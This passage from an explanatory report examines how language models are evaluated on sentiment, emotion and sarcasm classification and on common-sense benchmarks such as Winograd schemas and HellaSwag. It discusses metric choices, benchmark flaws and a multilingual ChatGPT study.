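F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. Macro-averaged F1, or macro F1, is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

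If 60 of 100 tweets are neutral, 25 negative and 15 positive, a model that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 60%. Its recall is 100% for neutral and 0% for the other two labels, an average of 33%. Its precision for neutral is 60%, so its F1 for that label is 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75. The other two labels have an F1 of 0 by convention, because the model never uses them. Macro F1 is therefore 0.75 / 3 = 0.25.

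Now take a second model that also gets 60 tweets right, with these answers:

| Gold label | Answered neutral | Answered negative | Answered positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (60 tweets) | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Negative (25 tweets) | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| Positive (15 tweets) | 2 | 1 | 12 |

The second model's F1 is 0.62 for neutral, 0.58 for negative and 0.59 for positive. Its accuracy is the same as the first model's, but its average recall is 67% and its macro F1 is 0.59. Some researchers instead report weighted F1, which weights each label by its number of items. Weighted F1 is 0.45 for the first model and 0.60 for the second, so it gives the empty strategy a higher score than macro F1 does.

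Macro F1 depends too heavily on a few examples when a label is extremely rare. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of Facebook posts labelled with four emotions, in which only one or two test posts expressed fear. A quarter of the score depended on those posts.

Precision and recall can also reveal a bias that accuracy doesn't show. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. With a basic prompt, Google's Gemini reached 85% accuracy. It identified 99% of the negative sentences but only 72% of the positive ones, so most of its mistakes were positive sentences that it labeled negative. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 91%.

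### Sarcasm and other hard cases

"The war has created millions of refugees" reports a terrible event without any sign of how the writer feels. For such texts, Mohammad's longer questionnaire has separate questions about the writer's emotional state, the writer's attitude to the target, and how most people see the target. For a similar sentence about the war, the answer to the last question is "negative", but the text gives no clue to the writer's state. A test with a single label can record only one of these answers. This matters for chatbots because people often state bad news flatly. The message "my dog died this morning" contains no emotional word, but hardly anyone would treat it as neutral.

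Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of inference with 442 items from laptop and restaurant reviews that express sentiment only indirectly. ChatGPT got 55.0% right, slightly less than the 56.1% it would have got by always giving the most common label. T5, a 770-million-parameter model they had fine-tuned on similar items, got 67.1%.

Reported opinion is hard to classify because people often quote or repost what they disagree with. For the stance dataset, Mohammad and colleagues told annotators to treat an echoed opinion as the writer's own if nothing else revealed the writer's view. Annotators need some such rule, but a model can't infer from the tweet which one they followed.

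A sarcastic writer's mood and attitude can be opposite. Mohammad notes that people may enjoy mocking something they dislike, and gives sarcasm its own option on the shorter questionnaire. For the clips in *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (2022), annotators recorded both the emotion the speaker shows and the one behind it.

It is also hard to establish whether a text is sarcastic. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020) distinguishes sarcasm that readers perceive from sarcasm that writers intend. Readers often disagree, partly because they lack the common ground the writer relied on. Asking writers to label their own texts avoids this disagreement, but the gold label may then depend on an intention that no stranger could detect.

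Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Emo-Jev*, tested five current models zero-shot on both kinds of data. On 784 tweets from a 2018 irony competition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a macro F1 of 0.79 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 0.86. On the 1,400 test items in iSarcasmEval, which the writers labeled themselves, they scored 0.65 and 0.75. The other three models also did worse on iSarcasmEval. This is consistent with intended sarcasm being harder to detect, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

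Small models trained to detect sarcasm can still outperform models that haven't been trained on the task. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) reports results on MUStARD++, a set of video clips. A support vector machine, a type of classifier from the 1990s, had a macro F1 of 0.70 after training on the task, while the best zero-shot model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, had 0.63. Further training on sarcasm raised a smaller Qwen model from 0.55 to 0.72. The zero-shot models here were all fairly small, so a leading chatbot might do better.

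### English results in 2023

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatGPT, working zero-shot, with versions of T5 that they had fine-tuned separately on each dataset. The table gives accuracy.

| Test | ChatGPT | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences, two labels (SST-2) | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Tweets, three labels | 69.4% | 67.7% |
| Film review sentences, five labels (SST-5) | 48.0% | 56.8% |
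| Business reviews, five labels (Yelp-5) | 52.4% | 65.6% |

Each test used at most 500 items, which gives a margin of error of about four points either way, so the first two rows are effectively ties. T5's lead on the five-label tests is too large to be due to chance. The line between "positive" and "very positive" is largely a convention, and T5 had thousands of examples to learn it from.

T5 was further ahead when the model had to find each aspect in a review as well as label it. On restaurant reviews from 2014, T5 had an F1 of 0.75 and ChatGPT had 0.54. Some of this gap came from the rules for marking aspects. Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge a small sample of the large language models' answers on this task. Judges who had studied the dataset's rules accepted 58%, while a judge who saw only the prompt accepted 68%.

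Kocoń and colleagues tested ChatGPT on a larger sample of the same three-label tweets and got a less favourable result. ChatGPT had a macro F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.72 for the best specialised model. The two studies don't really conflict, because they used different scores and compared ChatGPT with different models. A general-purpose model like T5 is easier to match than the best available system for tweets. On GoEmotions, ChatGPT scored 0.26 and the specialised model 0.53, even though the researchers had told ChatGPT how many emotions to name for each comment.

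### English results since 2025

Zhang and Yu tested the five current models on all 12,284 tweets. Their macro F1 ranged from 0.68 for Qwen 3.7 Plus to 0.71 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-mini, with GPT-6 Luna at 0.70. All five beat the 2023 ChatGPT, but none reached the 0.72 of the specialised model from the same year. On the five-label film sentences, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 59% accuracy, above the fine-tuned T5's 57%, and GPT-6 Luna reached 55%.

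These gains are small given how much language models improved at other tasks over those three years. One reason may be that neither GPT-6 Luna nor Gemini 3.8 Flash is its maker's strongest model. Another is probably the labels. If annotators marked a mildly annoyed tweet as neutral, a model that labels it negative loses a point. When Zhang and Yu asked the models to reason before answering, 17 of the 40 scores across their eight tests of sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and humour rose and 23 fell. This suggests that the mistakes were not mainly failures of reasoning.

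Piccolo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what fine-tuned models learn from the labels. They tested GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, on ten datasets in five languages, using only texts that express joy, sadness, anger or fear. They also fine-tuned two encoders, which are small classification models built on XLM-R. The encoder in the table averaged 0.717 across the datasets when they trained it on each one in turn, compared with 0.706 for GPT-6 Luna. The English results, in macro F1, are more revealing than these averages.

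| English dataset | Training texts | GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | Encoder trained on this dataset | Encoder trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoEvent (tweets) | 1,995 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| SemEval-2018 (tweets) | 4,257 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GoEmotions (Reddit) | 24,802 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The encoder beats GPT-6 Luna by 0.22 on GoEmotions, but loses on the same comments when its training examples come from elsewhere. Its advantage must therefore come from learning the style of Reddit comments and the habits of the GoEmotions annotators. The amount of training data may also matter, since GoEmotions has by far the most, but Piccolo and colleagues treat that only as a hypothesis because the datasets differ in many other ways. They estimate that either approach could plausibly win by about 0.2 on a new dataset.

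The kind of label also seems to matter. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), zero-shot models matched or beat a fine-tuned model on plain sentiment, but most did worse than fine-tuned models at sorting texts by genre or topic. According to the paper, this is because "positive" and "negative" are broad categories that a model can apply without training, while genre and topic labels follow specific guidelines.

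### Feelings in a dialogue

People write tweets and reviews for strangers, so they usually include the context a reader needs. A turn in a conversation can depend entirely on what came before. "They called back" is good news from someone who has applied for a job, but may be frightening from someone waiting for medical results.

MELD, one of the standard datasets for emotion in conversation, consists of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Each utterance has one of seven labels: neutral, joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust or surprise. *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) describes a MELD conversation with six different emotions in seven utterances, so a single label for the whole conversation would leave out most of them.

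MELD's annotators could see the rest of the dialogue, but researchers often give a model one utterance at a time. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-audio, an OpenAI model that accepts speech, on 704 utterances with and without the preceding turns. The preceding turns raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.5% with text alone, and from 52.3% to 56.5% with text and sound. These gains are smaller than one might expect. Either most of the utterances make the emotion clear on their own, or the model made poor use of the context.

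Neutral utterances make up 48.1% of MELD's test set, so always answering "neutral" would give 48% accuracy, a weighted F1 of 0.31 and a macro F1 of 0.09. According to *Do LLMs Feel?* (2025), researchers usually report weighted F1, which makes their systems look better at rare emotions than they are. The system in *CLEAR* (2026), which is trained on MELD, has a weighted F1 of 0.70 but a macro F1 of 0.57. Its F1 is 0.50 for sadness and 0.40 for fear, which has 50 test utterances. The gap between weighted and macro F1 can be much wider for zero-shot models. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), Qwen-32B has a weighted F1 of 0.77 but a macro F1 of 0.41 on one dataset, even with the conversation so far in its prompt.

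A chatbot that receives only text also misses the speaker's voice, and how much it loses depends on the dataset. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) compares zero-shot models on MELD and on IEMOCAP, a set of conversations between two people. The text-only model Gemma3-27b had a macro F1 of 0.47 on MELD, above the best speech model's 0.43, but its 0.54 on IEMOCAP was far below the best speech model's 0.77. MELD is therefore closer to what a chatbot faces when it reads typed messages, but its lines come from a comedy script. Scriptwriters have to make feelings obvious to an audience, whereas someone typing to a chatbot may not reveal them at all.

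## What the common-sense test measures

Someone who sticks a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not in the pin. Hardly anyone would say so, but a reader has to know it to understand "when I pulled the pin out, it had a hole". *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, gives this example. Benchmarks test this kind of everyday knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but a model can often pick the right option without that knowledge.

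### Kinds of common sense

In *AI's hardest problem?*, an article for general readers, Marcus and Davis define common sense as "knowledge that is commonly held", the basic facts that one expects ordinary people to know. Their examples include the facts that people don't like losing money, that money goes in a wallet and that a wallet goes in a pocket. Common-sense reasoning combines such facts. A listener who knows these three can work out why a friend who left a coat on the train is worried about money, though none of them is about coats or trains.

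In their 2015 review, Davis and Marcus describe how well computers could handle several kinds of common sense. They considered temporal reasoning, which deals with order and duration, largely solved because it usually comes down to a few simple inequalities. For example, Mozart was born before Beethoven and died at a younger age, so he must have died first. Causal reasoning often needs only the direction of a change. If the number of foxes falls, fewer rabbits die, at least in the short term.

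Physical reasoning gets difficult when shape matters. A basketball rolls smoothly in any direction, but an American football won't roll smoothly end over end, and working that out takes three-dimensional geometry. Social reasoning involves what people believe about one another. In *The Godfather*, a man named Woltz finds his horse's severed head in his bed. Viewers understand that Tom Hagen arranged this so that Woltz would realise how easily Hagen could have him killed.

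Everyday remarks often mix these kinds of knowledge. Understanding the message about the cancelled flight and the noon wedding, for instance, requires knowing about both time and people's wishes. Many common-sense conclusions also hold only by default. We assume a bird can fly unless we learn that it is a penguin. A test question therefore usually has a most plausible answer rather than a provable one.

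### Five tests and their questions

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them as a test in 2010 and named them after Terry Winograd, who had used such a pair in a 1972 thesis. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" is the suitcase. The model gets one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and has to identify what the pronoun refers to. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as picking the nearer noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so on average it does no better than guessing.

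*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists two further rules that exclude giveaways. One excludes a schema in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. The other excludes a schema in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" tend to occur together in text. Without such giveaways, to pick the right noun a model should need knowledge of the world, such as the fact that an object must be smaller than its container. Davis wrote most of the schemas by hand in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour.

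COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests knowledge of causes and effects. Gordon's web page *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* describes 1,000 questions, each with a premise and two options. The correct option is the more plausible cause or effect of the premise. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) gives an example that asks for the effect of "The bananas ripened". "We ate them" is correct and "We squeezed them" is wrong. Some people do squeeze fruit to see if it is ripe, so a right answer shows that the model ranks the two outcomes as most people would.

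In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that couldn't be answered by word association alone. From ConceptNet, the same database of everyday statements that Young and colleagues added to a dialogue system, they took a concept such as "river" and three others that have the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Online workers then wrote a question for each of the three, which had to be the only one of them that answered it correctly. For "waterfall", a worker asked where on a river you can "hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day". The worker also added two wrong answers, "pebble" from ConceptNet and "mountain" of their own.

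Talmor and colleagues collected 12,247 questions this way and examined 100 of them to see what knowledge a person would use to answer them. Forty-one involved knowing which things are found near each other, 23 involved causes and effects, and 15 involved social conventions. Only three involved preconditions, meaning what must be true before something else can happen. CommonsenseQA therefore has very few questions about the unstated conditions that listeners often have to supply.

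PIQA covers how people use everyday objects, and each question has two possible solutions. *GPT-Neo for commonsense reasoning* (2022) describes a question about pizza sauce whose right answer is to "mix extra paprika into the sauce to brighten the flavor". According to *POSQA* (2023), PIQA has more than 16,000 questions for training and about 5,000 for development and testing. The paper that introduced it, *PIQA* (2019), argues that anyone can learn only a limited amount about the world from language alone. A right answer should therefore show physical knowledge that people mostly get from seeing and handling things. The paper adds that matching human scores by fine-tuning heavily on similar questions would defeat the test's purpose.

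HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick what happens next in a story from four possible endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, built it after BERT had nearly matched people on its predecessor, SWAG, scoring 86.7% against their 88%. BERT still scored 74.8% on SWAG when they removed the opening of each story and left only the four endings. It scored 60.4% when they also scrambled the words of each ending, though guessing would give 25%. BERT had learned to recognise the style of the wrong endings, which a weaker language model had written.

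For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues took openings and real endings from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. A better model, OpenAI's original GPT, wrote the wrong endings. The researchers replaced the wrong endings that BERT could easily tell from the real ones. After many rounds, the remaining wrong endings were hard for BERT to spot, and people then removed any that seemed realistic. On the finished test, people answered 95.6% of the questions correctly and BERT answered 47.3%.

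*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an item headed "Roof shingle removal", which begins with a man sitting on a roof. It offers four continuations: he wraps a pair of skis, rips off tiles, holds a Rubik's cube or starts pulling up roofing. Picking the last, which is marked correct, should show that the model can tell what follows from a situation, but ripping off tiles seems almost as good an answer.

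None of these tests samples common sense as a whole. According to *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022), researchers have built many such benchmarks ad hoc, with little sign of a formal theory behind them. A high score on any of the five reflects performance on the questions that test's makers thought of or found convenient to generate.

### How the Winograd challenge fell

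Levesque offered the schemas as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a program tries to convince human judges in a typed conversation that it is a person. To pass, the program has to lie about what it is, and it can fill the time with jokes and evasions that take no reasoning. Judges also disagree. Kocijan and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that was "clearly non-intelligent" but was still credited with passing. The schemas don't require judges, because each has one right answer, and Levesque argued that it would be hard to get them right by trickery.

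People score around 95% on the test, and for several years no system came close. Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best answered 58% of 60 pronoun questions from published texts correctly. In May 2019 Kocijan's team reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. Each team further trained a large pretrained language model on similar pronoun questions.

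Davis and Leora Morgenstern, one of his co-authors on the paper, helped create the challenge, but they concede that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would beat the challenge without any understanding.

Word association gives away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the writer has to get "it" repaired. A model can pick the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. Kocijan and colleagues also cite a study in which Elazar and others attributed the high scores to lax scoring, flaws like this one, and relevant knowledge that models had picked up from huge training texts. Models did much worse once the researchers corrected for these problems. Even when models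 picked the right noun, they often couldn't pick the right explanation for it. A model could therefore score 90% with very little common sense, though this doesn't prove that the models of 2019 had none.

Writing more schemas didn't solve the problem. Online workers wrote about 44,000 similar fill-in-the-blank sentences for Winogrande, but Kocijan and colleagues say many of them break Levesque's rules.

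### Comparing probabilities or asking for an answer

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can therefore score a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. They attach each option to the question in turn and look up how probable the model finds each of its tokens. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole option, but it favours short options, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Chizhov and colleagues therefore use the average of the logarithms:

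score = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(token | everything before it)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

Suppose one option has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and another has four tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The short option has the higher product (0.10 versus 0.036), but the long option has the higher average logarithm (−0.83 versus −1.15). Adjusting for length can therefore decide the answer. It can also overcorrect, because tokens late in a text are easier to predict, which raises the average for long options. On HellaSwag, Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time when it wasn't.

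The other method is to show the model all the options and ask it to name one. The model can compare them, as a person would, and researchers can use this method even if a chatbot's maker doesn't reveal the probabilities. But the model has to follow the instruction, so Chizhov and colleagues used it only for their larger models. The open model Qwen 2.5 32B got 84% of HellaSwag right by probability and 92% when it named an option. OLMo 2 32B, another open model, got 87% and 86%, so which of the two scores higher depends on the method.

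### The HellaSwag audit

Developers have reported HellaSwag scores for models from GPT-4 to Gemma 3, and many use the benchmark to choose between versions of a model during development. Chizhov and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2026, audited all 10,042 items in the validation set, which researchers normally use because the answers to the official test set are secret. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each item for a list of faults. They told it which option was labeled correct, so the audit didn't depend on Gemini solving the items.

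| Fault | All items | From video captions (3,243) | From WikiHow (6,799) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible distractors | 85.1% | 67.8% | 93.3% |
| Language errors in the distractors | 68.6% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Language errors in the question | 30.9% | 46.1% | 23.6% |
| Language errors in the correct option | 24.1% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
| Several correct options | 8.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| Ethically troubling content | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
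| Incoherent question | 4.0% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Correct option illogical in context | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Wrong option marked as best | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Incoherent correct option | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

A distractor counted as implausible only if it made no sense by itself, such as a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Faults in a distractor make an item easier, while faults in the correct option make it harder. Llama 3.2 1B got 62% of all items right, 65% of those with language errors in the distractors, and 52% of those with language errors in the correct option.

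Gemini's labels are judgements, so Chizhov and colleagues had two people label 100 of the items as well. On language errors in the distractors, Gemini agreed with them 72% and 69% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%). On implausible distractors, Gemini agreed with one person 79% of the time and with the other only 47%. The two people agreed with each other 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. When they listed other options that would also be correct, their lists hardly overlapped with each other or with Gemini's.

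The figure for language errors is therefore fairly reliable, while the 85.1% and 8.0% figures depend heavily on who is judging. Judges can still disagree somewhat about language errors. In a later check, Chizhov and colleagues used a smaller Google model, which found language errors in 60% of the distractor sets but in only 12% of the correct options, half of Gemini's figure.

### Answering without the question

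Another part of the audit doesn't depend on these labels. Chizhov and colleagues tested ten models with the question removed, leaving only the four endings, and again with "Lorem ipsum" filler in its place. On average, 68% of predictions stayed the same without the question, and about 65% with the filler. When scored by probability, Qwen 2.5 32B got 62% right without the question and 84% with it. When it named an option instead, it got 70% and 92%.

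HellaSwag is supposed to measure whether a model can tell what follows from a situation. If the model gives the same answer when the situation is missing, that answer is poor evidence of the ability. A model could also get a high score, or beat another model, by spotting clumsy or nonsensical text, and the score alone doesn't show whether it used that skill or common sense.

Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag is still somewhat useful for measuring a model's general ability, and the question added 22 points to Qwen's accuracy under both methods. The 68% figure doesn't mean that 68% of every score is worthless, because some predictions would stay the same by luck, and a model that can find the right ending without the question may still use the question when it has one. Rejecting the vinyl seats may even take a little common sense.

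Memorised answers probably don't explain the result, because the models also repeated many of the same wrong answers, and three of the small models repeated more wrong answers than right ones. All ten models got the same 18% of questions right without seeing them. If ten models guessed independently, they would all be right on about one question in a million, so something in those endings must reveal the right answer.

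Chizhov and colleagues then ran similar checks on PIQA and Winogrande with one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B.

| Gemma 3 12B | HellaSwag | PIQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with the question | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Accuracy without the question | 65% | 77% | 50% |
| Accuracy with filler | 52% | 71% | 49% |
| Same prediction without the question | 59% | 81% | 50% |
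| Language errors in the question | 35% | 20% | 39% |
| Language errors in the distractors | 60% | 34% | 0% |

PIQA has the same weakness as HellaSwag. On both, Gemma kept about three-quarters of its lead over guessing when the question was removed. Winogrande's options are single words, which give no clue to the answer without the sentence, so Gemma's score fell to chance. This makes Winogrande the better design, although Gemma scored only nine points above chance with the sentence included.

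In a further check, "none of the above" replaced the correct option. Gemma chose it for only 6% of the questions it had previously got right in HellaSwag, 8% in PIQA and 5% in Winogrande. It may have been biased against that answer in general. It may also have been picking the least bad option all along, without assessing whether any of them made sense.

### How common is common sense?

If common sense is knowledge that people hold in common, a gold label is only fair when most people would give the same answer. High human scores on these tests are weaker evidence of such agreement than they seem, because the makers raised the scores by selecting items. When Zellers and colleagues first tried their video-caption items on people, accuracy was only 60%. They replaced wrong endings that people found realistic and kept the 25,000 items with the most agreement, and accuracy rose to 94%. They also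 calculated human accuracy from the majority vote of five people, which hides individual disagreements.

Talmor and colleagues had two workers check each CommonsenseQA question and kept it if at least one of them chose the gold answer. People choose the gold answer for 88.9% of the questions in the finished test. Ten workers wrote more than 85% of the questions.

Some everyday knowledge varies from place to place. In one Winograd schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and "he" is either hurt or ungrateful. Kocijan and colleagues note that this schema might work less well in a culture where college is nearly free. *CIKQA* (2022) goes further and calls common sense "a kind of preference rather than fixed knowledge". That describes the ripe bananas example better than the trophy and suitcase one, since whether a trophy fits in a suitcase doesn't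 depend on custom.

People therefore probably agree more about physical facts than about gratitude or manners, but a test with a single gold label scores both the same way. A chatbot that gives a minority answer loses a point, even if many users would have said the same. To separate unusual answers from foolish ones, researchers would have to compare a model's answers with the full spread of answers from a large and varied group, rather than from two or five people per question.

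### Whether to walk to the car wash

Strong models have little room left to improve on the older tests. Qwen 2.5 32B, which is far from the strongest model available, scores 92% on HellaSwag, within four points of the human score. Researchers have therefore turned to questions that look easy but mislead models.

One of the best-known common-sense tests for chatbots began as a post on the social network Mastodon. A user told four chatbots (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four said to walk. The right answer is to drive, even over such a short distance, because the car has to be at the car wash. Only three of the 100 CommonsenseQA questions required this kind of knowledge about preconditions.

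*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares the probabilities that seven models give to "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer. Six of them gave "walk" a higher probability in all six wordings of the question, on average by factors ranging from about nine to about a million. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The goal had some effect on the other six, which leaned less towards walking than they did for a trip to a coffee shop. But distance still affected their answers in the same way for both trips, although it shouldn't matter when the car is needed at the destination. The models had no chance to reason before answering, so they might do better in ordinary use.

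The surrounding instructions can matter more than the question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials when its only instructions were a structured reasoning method called STAR. When two longer sets of instructions included the same method, it answered "drive" in none of 20 trials with one set and six of 20 with the other. Even on a question this simple, the right answer didn't always come with the right reason. Four of those six replies didn't mention that the car had to be there, and another five replies mentioned it but didn't recommend driving.

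*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, with 1,145 requests that can't succeed. They include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres underwater, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain and paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request contains numbers that invite a calculation. To pass, a chatbot has to point out the problem and avoid giving a plan that ignores it. The table gives the pass rates for five of the 12 models.

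| Model | All requests | Requests with a missing prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 9.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 6.2% |

These rates don't show how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that a strong model had already failed on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also since released stronger models than those in the table. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, and it roughly follows the models' general ability.

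Missing knowledge explains only some of the failures. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went along with the request in 44% of cases, and passed in only 27%. Models often answered correctly when Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant facts without the surrounding task, and adding a short instruction to the prompt raised pass rates substantially. The models had difficulty bringing up a fact that nobody had asked about. Multiple-choice tests seldom require this, but a user who asks whether to walk or drive doesn't list "the car has to be there" as an option.

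## Turning a chatbot's reply into a score

To score a chatbot, researchers choose the test items, write a prompt, turn each reply into a label and pick a formula. Each choice can change the result. The study by Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro is a useful example because it covers both tests in five languages and describes almost every step. Its results apply only to the ChatGPT version dated 24 May 2023.

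### From 300 items to a percentage

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro chose English, Spanish, German, French and Italian, partly because they have many speakers and partly because earlier multilingual tests of ChatGPT had concentrated on Asian languages. The sentiment items were tweets from UMSAB, a collection of eight older datasets, and the common-sense items were five-option questions from X-CSQA. They drew 300 items at random for each task and language, 3,000 in all, with equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral tweets.

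ChatGPT gave content warnings for some items about topics such as sex and drugs. The researchers couldn't predict which items would trigger a warning, so they removed these items by hand as they found them. The scores therefore don't count the warnings as failures, though a user who sent one of these items might not have got a useful answer.

The prompt told ChatGPT what to do, what it would receive and how to reply. For sentiment, each answer had to follow the form "Sentiment (confidence%)", such as "Negative (80%)". For common sense, the letter of the chosen option replaced the sentiment. In early trials without this instruction, ChatGPT often explained its answers and didn't give its confidence as a number, which would have made the replies hard for a program to read. A professional translator put the prompt into the other four languages, but the labels "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral"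 stayed in English.

To save time, the researchers sent the 300 items in 20 blocks of 15, repeating the prompt before each block. When a block had about 20 tweets, ChatGPT often lost track of the task and just described them. ChatGPT also sometimes gave different answers to the same block, so the researchers sent 75 of the items for each task and language three more times.

| Language | Sentiment accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Common-sense accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
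|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.0% | 79.3% | 70.0% | 85.4% |
| French | 63.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% | 80.7% |
| Italian | 69.0% | 74.9% | 60.6% | 82.3% |
| Spanish | 68.7% | 80.0% | 64.3% | 83.9% |
| German | 68.0% | 78.1% | 65.0% | 82.4% |

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro used a chi-squared test to check whether accuracy depended on language. The test gave p = 0.52 for sentiment and p = 0.21 for common sense, meaning that if ChatGPT were equally accurate in all five languages, differences at least this large would occur by chance 52% and 21% of the time. They concluded that ChatGPT is equally accurate in all five.

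They also compared ChatGPT with published scores for XLM-R. On sentiment, ChatGPT scored well below XLM-R in French and German and about the same in the other three languages. On common sense, it scored higher in all five, by about 2 to 9 points. They concluded that ChatGPT was better suited to common-sense reasoning than to sentiment analysis, but called the sentiment comparison rough because ChatGPT had answered only a sample of the items.

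### How much 300 items can show

A different random sample of 300 items would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 300, the margin is 5.4 points either way, so a score of 65% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 70%. Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro don't report this margin, and the other calculations in this part aren't theirs either.

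The difference between two languages' scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both could be off. With 300 items per language, two scores near 65% have to differ by about 7.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If ChatGPT's true accuracy were 70% in one language and 65% in another, a test of that size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 1,400 items per language.

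The results are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT is equally accurate in the five languages. They make a very large gap unlikely, but a gap of five points could easily have gone unnoticed. The largest difference in the table is just over nine points, between English and Italian on common sense. Tested alone, it would be significant (p = 0.02), but it is the largest among ten possible pairs of languages, and correcting for that raises p to about 0.16. The researchers expected that a significant difference might appear with more or harder tasks.

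The results table gives each accuracy with a figure such as "± 1.5", which is the standard deviation across the four runs of the same 75 items. It measures how much ChatGPT's score changed when the same items were run again, so it can't be used as a margin of error for ChatGPT's accuracy on other items.

### Which task was harder

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro call common sense the harder task because ChatGPT's accuracy was generally lower on it. But a chatbot that guessed at random would get 33% of the sentiment items right and only 20% of the common-sense questions. A standard correction for guessing rescales accuracy so that chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

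corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula gives (0.690 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 53.5% for English sentiment and (0.700 − 0.200) / 0.800 = 62.5% for English common sense. The study did not use this formula. The table shows the formula's results for each language, calculated from the number of correct answers.

| Language | Sentiment, corrected | Common sense, corrected |
|---|---|---|
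| English | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| French | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Italian | 53.5% | 50.8% |
| Spanish | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| German | 52.0% | 56.3% |

Before the correction, scores were higher for common sense than for sentiment analysis only in English and French. After it, they are also higher in Spanish and German, and Italian is the only language in which common sense still looks harder.

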